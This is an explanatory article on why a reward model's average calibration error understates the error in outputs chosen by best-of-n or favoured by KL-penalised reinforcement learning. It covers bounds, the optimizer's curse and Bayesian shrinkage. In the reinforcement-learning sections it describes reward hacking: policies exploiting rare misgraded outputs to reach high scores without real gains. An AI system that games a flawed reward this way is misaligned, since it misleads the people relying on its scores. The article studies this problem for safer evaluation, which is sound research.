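# Why average calibration misleads when only top-scored outputs are selected

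## What do average calibration error and selection by score mean?

A reward model scores the outputs of an AI system. Each score estimates the output's true reward, which is its quality as determined by a judgement that is impractical to obtain every time. For an answer to a maths problem, the true reward can be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For an essay, it might be the verdict of a careful human reader. Developers of language models use reward models to choose among outputs a model has already written, and to train a model to write outputs that score better.

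Both uses favour the highest scores, but the usual checks on a reward model average over all the outputs it scores. A reward model is calibrated when its scores match the outputs' true rewards. Because very few outputs receive the highest scores, those scores can be badly wrong even when the model is close to calibrated on average.

### Choosing and training by score

The simplest way to choose an output is best-of-n. The language model writes n candidate outputs for a prompt, where n is the selection budget. The reward model scores each candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model stays the same, but the extra candidates take more computing time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Whether or Where?* that the procedure depends only on the ranks of the scores, so doubling every score or adding ten to each doesn't change which candidate is returned.

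Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which researchers in this field call the policy. Training raises the probability of outputs that score well, and a penalty holds the policy near the original model so that it keeps what it learned earlier. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise, averaged over the training prompts x, as

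$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[S(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the original model and S(x,y) is the score of output y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the original model. If the policy produced only outputs from a set that together made up 1% of the original model's outputs, and kept their relative frequencies, it would have moved by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The coefficient λ is the penalty per nat.

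The policy that maximises this expression multiplies each output's original probability by e^(S/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, gives this formula in a rearranged form. With λ = 0.5, if one output scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², about 7.4. The distances between scores therefore matter in reinforcement learning, but not in best-of-n. Both procedures shift probability towards the highest-scoring outputs, and the shift increases as n grows or λ shrinks.

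### Calibration and its average error

Write S for an output's score and Y for its true reward. The score is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=S$$

that is, if the outputs that receive any given score have that score as their average true reward. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give the plain version: of the candidates with a score of 0.6, about 60% should turn out well. The condition concerns groups. A score of 0.6 on an output that is simply wrong is no violation, provided enough of the other 0.6s are right.

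Few outputs share exactly the same score, so in practice one sorts them into bins. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main measure for image and text classifiers. For M bins and N outputs in all,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\bar{Y}_m-\bar{S}_m\right|$$

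where |B_m| is the number of outputs in bin m, and the barred letters are the average true reward and average score in that bin. Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 answers to maths problems and somebody then checks every answer. With five bins of equal width, the (invented) results might look like this:

| Average score | Answers in bin | Share of all answers | Fraction correct | Gap | Share × gap |
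|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3,000 | 30% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| 0.30 | 3,000 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| 0.50 | 2,400 | 24% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0024 |
| 0.70 | 1,500 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.0030 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0154, which most people would call excellent, but answers in the top bin have an average score of 0.90 and are correct only half the time. Each bin is weighted by its share of the answers, so the 40-point gap in the top bin adds only 0.004 to the total, the same amount that a 1.3-point gap would add in the lowest bin. Eliminating the top bin's gap would lower the ECE only to 0.0114. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.40. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

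The average is still useful. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) cites a result that if someone treats predictions as probabilities and the stakes of each decision are bounded, the average loss from miscalibration is at most a fixed multiple of the ECE. But that average covers all the predictions, while someone who selects by score acts only on answers from the top bin, where the gap is 0.40.

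ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Hartline and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Ten equal-width bins separate the two forecasts and give an ECE of 0.50. Five equal-width bins put both forecasts in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, where the average forecast is 50% and it rains on 50% of days, so the ECE is zero.

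*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) lists this sensitivity among the most common criticisms of ECE, and reports evidence that bins with equal numbers of cases give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. But equal-count bins can hide error among the highest scores. Ten equal-count bins for the table above would group its 100 top answers with 900 from the next bin down. If those 900 were typical of their bin, the measured gap would shrink from 0.40 to about 0.06.

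### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

Rank accuracy is how often a reward model gives the better of two outputs a higher score. It is usually the main metric on reward-model benchmarks, and it is separate from calibration.

A score can be calibrated and still be useless for ranking. About 35% of the answers in the table are correct, so a reward model that gave every answer 0.35 would have an ECE close to zero, lower than that of the model in the table. But all candidates would tie, so best-of-n would pick among them at random. Pavlovic makes the same point with a classifier that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence when 70% of the pictures show cats.

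A reward model that gives 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.7 to every wrong one ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n returns a correct answer whenever the candidates include one. But if 35% of answers are correct, its ECE is 0.49, mostly because every answer scored 0.7 is wrong, when a probability of 0.7 would mean it was probably right.

Actual reward models are seldom at either extreme. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that asks for the best of four responses to each prompt. They converted each model's scores into probabilities that each response was the best, then compared those probabilities with the outcomes. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest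 that confidence tracks correctness less well in such tasks because a small mistake can ruin an answer.

Rank accuracy is also an average, so it can miss errors among the top-scored answers. Two answers drawn at random from the table both come from the top 1% only about once in 10,000 pairs. Rank accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores barely differ among the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

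### What calibration means for a model trained on preferences

The examples so far have treated a score as a probability of being correct. Most reward models do not start out that way, because they learn from comparisons. People, or another AI system, look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then fits the scores to these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

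$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\sigma\left(S(x,y)-S(x,y')\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two outputs have the same score, each has an even chance of winning the comparison. A one-point gap gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as 103 and 102. Because both outputs answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change the fit to the data either, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a system that routes or blocks requests according to confidence needs a further calibration step on top of the raw score.

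Researchers therefore usually check such reward models on pairs. The higher-scored output should win in about 73% of pairs with a one-point gap. *RewardUQ* computes ECE this way, counting each pair in both orders, and reports values below 0.1 for reward models built on two sizes of the language model Qwen3.

A low calibration error on comparisons is compatible with every candidate being wrong. If raters prefer the tidier of two wrong proofs 73% of the time, a prediction of 73% is perfectly calibrated. Claiming that an answer is 80% likely to be correct requires outcome labels, meaning a sample of outputs that somebody has checked. These labels can be used to fit a map from score to success rate. Guo and colleagues describe two common maps: Platt scaling, which computes σ(a·S + b), and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary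 constant, so a single map for all prompts may be right overall and wrong for any particular one.

Preferences can also diverge from true reward. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) recounts a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues for cases where preferences depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. In these cases, if training draws its pairs uniformly, Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs by their average chance of winning a comparison, which may not match their average value to people. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer output A to output B, while the other 40% find A useless and B very good. A gets the higher score, and the prediction that A wins 60% of the time is exactly right, but B may still be the better output by a measure that accounts for how strongly raters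 feel.

### Overstatement and quality loss

Selection by score can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is overstatement, which is the average amount by which the chosen output's score exceeds its true reward. If the winner comes from the top bin of the table, its score is about 0.9 and its chance of being correct is 0.5, so the overstatement is about 0.4. This harms anyone who relies on the score, such as an engineer who skips the review of any code that scores above 0.85. Somani and colleagues found overstatement on a commercial advertising platform. Among the candidates that reached the auction, those with the highest scores were relevant 6 to 24 percentage points less often than their scores implied, and the inflated scores let unsuitable ads pass a quality threshold.

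Quality loss is the fall in the chosen output's true reward as selection becomes stronger. Suppose the candidates for a single prompt fall into the five bins in the proportions shown in the table. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates is then correct 64% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 256 is correct only 51% of the time, because the larger set nearly always includes a candidate from the top bin, where answers are correct less often than in the bin below. This harms the person who receives the output, who may never see a score. In reinforcement learning, stronger selection means a smaller λ or longer training, and the KL divergence measures how strong the selection has been.

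Either loss can occur without the other. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes two ads, each with a 50% click rate. A model predicts either 0.4 or 0.6 for each ad, with equal chances, so its estimate for each is right on average. The ad with the higher prediction wins the slot, and the winner's average prediction is 0.55. The viewer loses nothing because the ads are equally good, but a platform that bids according to the prediction may overcharge the advertiser.

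Conversely, halving every score in the table removes the overstatement in the top bin. Its average score becomes 0.45 against a true rate of 0.50, so the scores are, if anything, too low. Best-of-n still returns the same answers, and the fall from 64% to 51% remains. Halving the scores would matter under KL-penalised reinforcement learning, where it has the same effect on the best policy as doubling λ and keeps the policy closer to the original model.

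## How does a small average error become a large error in the chosen output?

An average calibration error weights each output by how often the original language model would write it. Best-of-n makes the highest-scored outputs up to n times as common and almost eliminates the rest, so an error confined to the top scores can count up to n times as heavily in the chosen output as in the average.

### Where the winner comes from

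For a given prompt, let an output's quantile u be the share of the original model's outputs that score lower. An output at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of what the model would write. Ignoring ties, a single random candidate is equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1, regardless of how the scores are distributed.

The winner of n independent candidates falls below a quantile q only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability qⁿ. So a share 1 − qⁿ of winners comes from above q, and differentiating qⁿ gives the density of the winner's quantile:

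$$p_n(u)=n\,u^{n-1}$$

The table shows what share of winners comes from the top of the ranking.

| Source of the winner | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of outputs | 10% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% | 64% |
| Top 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

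The density is also the factor by which selection changes an output's probability. With n = 64, it exceeds 1 only for the top 6.4% of outputs, so selection makes the other 94% less likely. The factor reaches its maximum of 64 at the very top of the ranking.

A real language model has a finite set of possible outputs, some of them quite probable. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that an output y is chosen in that case. It is the share of outputs that score no higher than y, raised to the power n, minus the share that score strictly lower, also raised to the power n. When y is improbable, this is very close to y's original probability multiplied by n uⁿ⁻¹.

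### A fault in the top 1%

Suppose a reward model's scores for one prompt are exactly calibrated on 99% of the outputs. The remaining 1% all receive 0.95, the highest score, but only 35% of them are correct. The gap in that group is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, which looks negligible.

The score of a single sampled output is too high by 0.006 on average. With best-of-64, 47% of the winners come from the faulty group, so the average overstatement is 0.47 × 0.60, or 0.28. With best-of-256, it is 0.55. The reward model and its ECE are the same in all three cases.

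A simple bound explains the growth. Write s(u) for the score at quantile u, and Q(u) for the response curve, which is the average true reward of outputs at that quantile. Then

$$\text{overstatement}=\int_0^1\left(s(u)-Q(u)\right)n\,u^{n-1}\,du\;\le\; n\int_0^1\left|s(u)-Q(u)\right|du=n\times\mathrm{ECE}$$

The inequality relies only on the fact that uⁿ⁻¹ is at most 1, so selection multiplies the weight of any quantile by at most n. The ECE must be calculated for a single prompt, with the gap taken at each score rather than across a wide bin. If the calculation pools many prompts, overstated outputs for one prompt can cancel understated outputs for another, and the bound no longer holds.

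The overstatement can be far below the bound. An ECE of 0.006 could also come from a uniform gap of 0.006 at every quantile, in which case the overstatement would be 0.006 for every n. If the faulty 1% had the lowest scores, best-of-64 would practically never return one of them. At worst, the whole error could sit in the top 0.6% of outputs, with scores of 1 for answers that are always wrong. Best-of-64 would then overstate its winners by 0.32. The same excellent ECE is therefore compatible with an overstatement anywhere from almost zero to about a third of the scale.

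### Published versions of the bound

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) applies the same cap on the weights to a different kind of error: how often the reward model orders two random outputs differently from the true reward, with a disagreement over a tie counted as half. When one of the two outputs is the best-of-n winner, this error is at most n times its average value. A reward model that misorders 0.5% of random pairs could therefore misorder up to 32% of the comparisons between a best-of-64 winner and a random output. So 99.5% rank accuracy on random pairs, like a low ECE, guarantees rather little about the winner.

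Squared error gives a bound that grows more slowly with n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overstatement is at most the square root of the product of the average squared weight and the mean squared gap. For best-of-n, the average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The same quantity appears in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), which bounds several measures of how far best-of-n moves from the original model. The table applies both bounds to the invented example, where the mean squared gap is 0.01 × 0.60² = 0.0036.

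| n | Actual overstatement | n × ECE | Squared-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0.55 | 1.54 | 0.68 |

The bound from ECE is almost exact for small n. By n = 256 it exceeds 1, which makes it useless for scores between 0 and 1, but the squared-error bound is still informative.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the true reward of a best-of-n winner falls short of what a good comparison policy would achieve. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because more candidates make it likelier that a good one is among them. The other part grows as the square root of the product of n and the reward model's mean squared error. They also construct problems in which the shortfall is about that large, up to logarithmic factors, so no proof that uses only the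 average error can remove the growth. In these problems, the scoring errors are on outputs that the original model rarely writes, and best-of-n encounters them only when n is large.

In both papers' analyses, reward-model error does more harm as n grows, but the papers disagree about whether best-of-n makes the best possible use of an imperfect reward model. Huang and colleagues find that it doesn't when the aim is a high expected true reward. Sriraman and Block find that best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when the aim is to win pairwise comparisons. They argue that comparisons are often the more meaningful standard because nobody observes a numerical true reward.

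### The winner's true reward

The density n uⁿ⁻¹ also gives the average true reward of the winner, V_n:

$$V_n=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Gui and colleagues treat this identity as standard and give a short proof. Each of the n candidates is equally likely to win, so V_n is n times the expected contribution of the first candidate, which contributes its true reward if it wins and zero otherwise. If that candidate is at quantile u, each of the others scores lower with probability u, and all n − 1 do with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over u gives the integral.

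In the five-bin table of maths answers, the identity explains why the accuracy of the selected answers falls from 64% at n = 16 to 51% at n = 256. Over that range, the share of winners from the top bin rises from 15% to 92%, while the share from the more reliable bin just below it falls from 79% to 8%. Whether V_n rises or falls with n depends on the shape of Q(u) near the top.

Researchers don't need a separate experiment for each n. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), a post on the mathematics of optimising an imperfect objective, the method is to draw K outputs, rank them by score and consider every possible subset of size n at once. The output ranked j from the bottom wins in a known fraction of those subsets:

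$$w_j=\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{K}{n}$$

Adding up the true rewards with these weights estimates V_n for every n up to K from the same checked outputs.

Gui and colleagues also work out what one more candidate contributes:

$$V_{n+1}-V_n=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

A new candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the best of the first n candidates falls below quantile u and the new one falls above it. This factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding a 65th candidate depends mostly on how Q changes around the 98.5th percentile, and the effect of adding a 1,001st on how it changes around the 99.9th.

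### Why tests at small n can miss the problem

A defect among very rare outputs has almost no effect until n is large enough for them to appear. Gui and colleagues prove a lemma that makes this precise. Take two response curves with values between 0 and 1 that are identical except in the top fraction d of outputs. Their best-of-n rewards can differ by at most

$$1-(1-d)^n\;\le\; n\,d$$

When n is much smaller than 1/d, the difference is tiny. It can reach about 63% of the full scale around n = 1/d, and it can approach the full scale for larger n. The left-hand expression is attainable, because the rewards differ by exactly that expression when the curves differ by 1 throughout the top fraction.

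Suppose every output in the top 0.01% by score is worthless but should have been perfect. In a best-of-64 test, this defect lowers the success rate by 0.64 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts and a success rate near 60%, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the drop could easily go undetected. In a best-of-10,000 test, the same defect lowers the success rate by 63 points.

Gui and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. For any tested budget K and any tolerance, however small, some response curve matches the observed one to within that tolerance at every n up to K, but its best-of-n reward eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen output. A curve that rises steadily up to n = 64 is therefore good evidence about budgets up to 64, but it guarantees nothing about larger ones. The lemma establishes only that such defects are possible, and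 experiments are needed to measure how often actual reward models have them.

### The same arithmetic in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no n, so researchers compare it with best-of-n through the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, this is the average logarithm of the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ over the winners. The average of ln u for a winner is −1/n, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

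This comes to 3.17 nats for n = 64 and 4.55 nats for n = 256. OpenAI's intuition for the formula is that best-of-n is roughly like choosing at random from the top 1/n of outputs, which would give exactly ln n.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model can write just two outputs, each with probability one half. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n candidates are unlikely to include a repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

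KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while the weight on the top outputs grows with n. Each additional nat therefore multiplies the largest weight by about 2.7, so a small divergence can represent very strong selection. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

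Theorists call the ideal policy for KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with its weights of e^(S/λ), an exponential tilt. To compare it with best-of-n, suppose that the scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so that an output's score is the same as its quantile. The density of the policy's outputs across the quantiles is then

$$p_\lambda(u)=\frac{e^{u/\lambda}}{\lambda\left(e^{1/\lambda}-1\right)}$$

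*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the KL divergence of this policy in closed form. For small λ, it is very close to ln(1/λ) − 1. To match the 3.17 nats of best-of-64, 1/λ must be about 65. The policy then draws 48% of its outputs from the top 1%, compared with 47% for best-of-64, and its largest weight is 65, compared with 64. At 10 nats, both procedures draw more than 99% of their outputs from the top 0.01%.

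The two densities resemble each other because the best-of-n density equals n e^((n−1) ln u), which is also an exponential tilt, but of the logarithm of the quantile instead of the score. Near the top of the ranking, where almost all the weight lies, ln u is almost equal to u − 1, so the two densities nearly coincide.

Weighting the score gap s(u) − Q(u) in the earlier bound by this density gives the same result. With uniform scores, the overstatement is at most about 1/λ times the ECE. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect on true reward. If a reward model ranks the best outputs in reverse order, the policy can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. If the reward model instead ranks only the top 10% correctly and misgrades everything else, the win rate quickly approaches the best achievable as the divergence grows.

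Other theoretical work supports the comparison. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the ideal KL-constrained policy as output length increases and n grows exponentially with it, under the simplifying assumption that an output's tokens are independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models in which tokens depend on earlier ones. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed and the variant has the same average score as the ideal policy, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the ideal policy's.

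### When scores are not uniform

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so assuming they are uniform does not change which output it selects. The exponential tilt also depends on the distances between scores, so making them uniform by converting them to quantiles changes the policy.

Outliers can affect the ideal policy much more than they affect best-of-n. Suppose that ordinary outputs have scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, but one output in a million has a faulty score of 20. Best-of-64 returns the faulty output about 0.006% of the time. The ideal policy with λ = 2 produces it 1.7% of the time, and halving the penalty to λ = 1 raises that to 99.6%. Best-of-n would need millions of candidates to return it that often.

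Huang and colleagues point out that, in general, the weights of a KL-penalised policy can be exponentially large, whereas those of best-of-n never exceed n. The invented outlier has a weight of almost a million when λ = 1, so the average error across the original model's outputs would need to be minuscule to guarantee anything once multiplied by that weight. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high scores despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. Heavy-tailed means that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

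### Where trained policies depart from the ideal

Training only approximates the ideal policy. Khalaf and colleagues explain that even sampling from that policy directly is impractical, because choosing each token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Training instead adjusts a network's parameters step by step, and the network uses the same parameters for every prompt.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, compared the ideal tilt with a policy trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without first fitting a reward model. A separate reward model stood in for human raters. At the same KL divergence, the trained policy achieved about half the gain of the ideal tilt. This is a reason not to judge a policy's quality by its KL divergence, but it provides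 little evidence about policies at 3 or 10 nats. Choi and colleagues were studying gentle optimisation, and their forecasts extend only to 0.10 nats, while even best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats.

According to OpenAI's post, "not all nats are equal". At small divergences, best-of-n gained more true reward per nat than reinforcement learning did. The equivalence between 10 nats and n = 60,000 therefore refers only to distance from the original model, and the two procedures may produce quite different outputs.

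The penalty may also do less than the theory suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against one reward model and used another, fixed reward model as the true reward. They found that, at a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the first model's score but didn't measurably improve the true reward, so the extra score was in effect overstatement. They caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

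The most important difference between training and best-of-n concerns outputs that the original model would almost never write. Best-of-n can only return something the original model has produced, so if the model writes a certain output once in a trillion attempts, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a trillion. Training does not have this limit. Suppose training makes that output 10% of everything the trained model writes and leaves the other outputs in their original proportions. The output is then 100 billion times as common as before, but the KL divergence from the original model is only 2.4 nats, less than that of best-of-64.

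A calibration test on the original model's outputs would almost certainly contain no example of that output. If its score is badly wrong, the error adds practically nothing to the ECE but affects one in ten of the policy's answers. The KL divergence doesn't reveal the error either, because it averages over all of the policy's outputs, and most of them have hardly changed. Detecting the error requires checking outputs from the trained policy.

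## Why does the winner disappoint even when every estimate is unbiased?

If every score contains random error that averages out to zero, the highest-scoring candidate still tends to be one whose error was positive, so its score tends to be too high. This can happen even when the scoring method has no fault specific to high scores. Oil companies encountered this problem long before reward models existed.

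### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why the industry had earned so little on drilling rights it bought at auction in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, sets out their reasoning. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate its worth without bias. Some estimates will be far too high and others far too low. Companies with high estimates bid more, so the winner is usually a company whose experts guessed too high. *On Competitive Bidding*, which supports this reasoning with a formal model, quotes the engineers' conclusion that a company's estimates can be right on average for the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. More rivals increase this error, so the engineers thought a bidder should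 feel worse about beating 50 others than about beating two or three.

Thaler also describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students guessed too low on average, at $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, so the winners overpaid by an average of $2.01.

The evidence from actual oil leases is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, while another, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that firms made a profit. Even in the second analysis, 12 of 18 firms or consortiums would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler distinguishes paying more than a tract is worth from merely finding that it is worth less than the experts estimated. The second is what we have called overstatement,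 and it can happen even to a bidder who makes a profit.

In 1984, Harrison and March applied the same reasoning to decisions in general in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. They argued that even without rival bidders, a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate is disappointed on average.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision-maker who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment would be about 2.04.

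The general proof is short. Write S for an option's estimate and Y for its true value. Let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. The chosen option has the higher estimate and the best option has the higher true value (or they tie), so

$$S_c\ge S_b\quad\text{and}\quad Y_c\le Y_b,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad S_c-Y_c\;\ge\;S_b-Y_b$$

Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the noise, so the right-hand side averages zero when the estimates are unbiased. The overstatement on the left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise can ever lift another option's estimate above b's. The noise doesn't have to be normal, equally large for every option, or independent between options.

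Smith and Winkler also simulated options of unequal value, but an error in their program made the disappointment look too small. Some of the corrected numbers from Smith and Winkler (2007) appear below. The separation is the distance between the true values of neighbouring options, in units of the noise.

| Separation | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected |
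|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The example of the three worthless options was correct, but the curse fades much more slowly as the options separate than the 2006 paper suggested. At a separation of 2, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.21 on average.

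### Two meanings of "unbiased"

The estimates in these examples are right on average for each true value:

$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid Y]=Y$$

Calibration reverses the condition E[S|Y] = Y. It requires E[Y|S] = S, meaning that items with the same estimate S have true values Y that average to S. Both conditions can be described as "the estimates are unbiased", but the optimizer's curse applies under the first and disappears under calibration.

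The disappointment vanishes if outputs that score 0.8 are worth 0.8 on average and the other candidates' scores carry no further information about the value of those outputs. Whoever selects an output sees only scores, so a winner that scores 0.8 is then also worth 0.8 on average, however many candidates it beat.

No imperfect score can satisfy both conditions. If E[S|Y] = Y, the average of S × Y equals the average of Y². If E[Y|S] = S, it equals the average of S². When both hold, all three averages are equal, so

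$$\mathbb{E}\left[(S-Y)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}[S^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[SY]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=0$$

and the score is never wrong. Unbiased noise makes scores more spread out than the true rewards. Calibrated scores are less spread out than the true rewards, because they leave out any differences in quality that the model can't detect.

In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that it is reasonable to choose using the estimates, but a mistake to use the same estimates afterwards to work out what the decisions are worth. In his example, a decision-maker picks the better-looking of two options in each of many separate situations. Averaging over the situations doesn't remove the bias, because the bias is in the same direction in all of them. Likewise, the average score of the winners for 10,000 prompts would be very precise but too high.

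### Shrinkage in a Gaussian example

Suppose the true rewards of a language model's outputs for one prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score adds an independent normal error, also with variance 1. A reward model usually gives the same output the same score every time, so the error here varies from one output to another. The scores then have a variance of 2.

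Among outputs with the same true reward, these scores average out to that reward. But outputs that score 2.5 have an average true reward of only 1.25. Such a score can come from an excellent output with a small error or a fairly good output with a large one, and fairly good outputs are much more common.

If true rewards have mean m and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², the average true reward at a given score is

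$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(S-m)$$

The fraction is 1/2 in the example, so the formula halves every score. Statisticians call this Bayesian shrinkage, and the prior is the distribution of true rewards before anyone has seen a score. The shrunken score is by definition the average true reward of outputs with that raw score, so it is calibrated, and the output with the highest shrunken score doesn't disappoint on average. Smith and Winkler recommend this remedy and describe it as "disciplined skepticism".

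The highest of n = 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average. The scores are √2 times as spread out, so the winner's score averages 2.50. Its true reward averages half of that, 1.25.

| n | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Overstatement | True reward of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
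| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this example, overstatement and true reward grow by the same amount as n increases. An engineer who cut n from 100 to 16 because the winners' scores were too optimistic would reduce both by 0.52. A widening gap between score and true reward therefore doesn't prove that stronger selection is harmful. Here it is never harmful, because a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, though that can stop being true when errors are heavy-tailed.

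An ordinary calibration test would also catch this problem, because it affects scores throughout the range rather than only the top 1%. The errors average zero over all outputs, but the high scores are too high and the low scores too low, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56.

Some evidence suggests that the Gaussian picture is a reasonable approximation for reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as a choice among normally distributed rewards, guided by M pairwise comparisons. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and any others have to be chosen without information about their rewards. This limit grows as the square root of log M. To test the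 formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, for both best-of-n and exponentially tilted policies.

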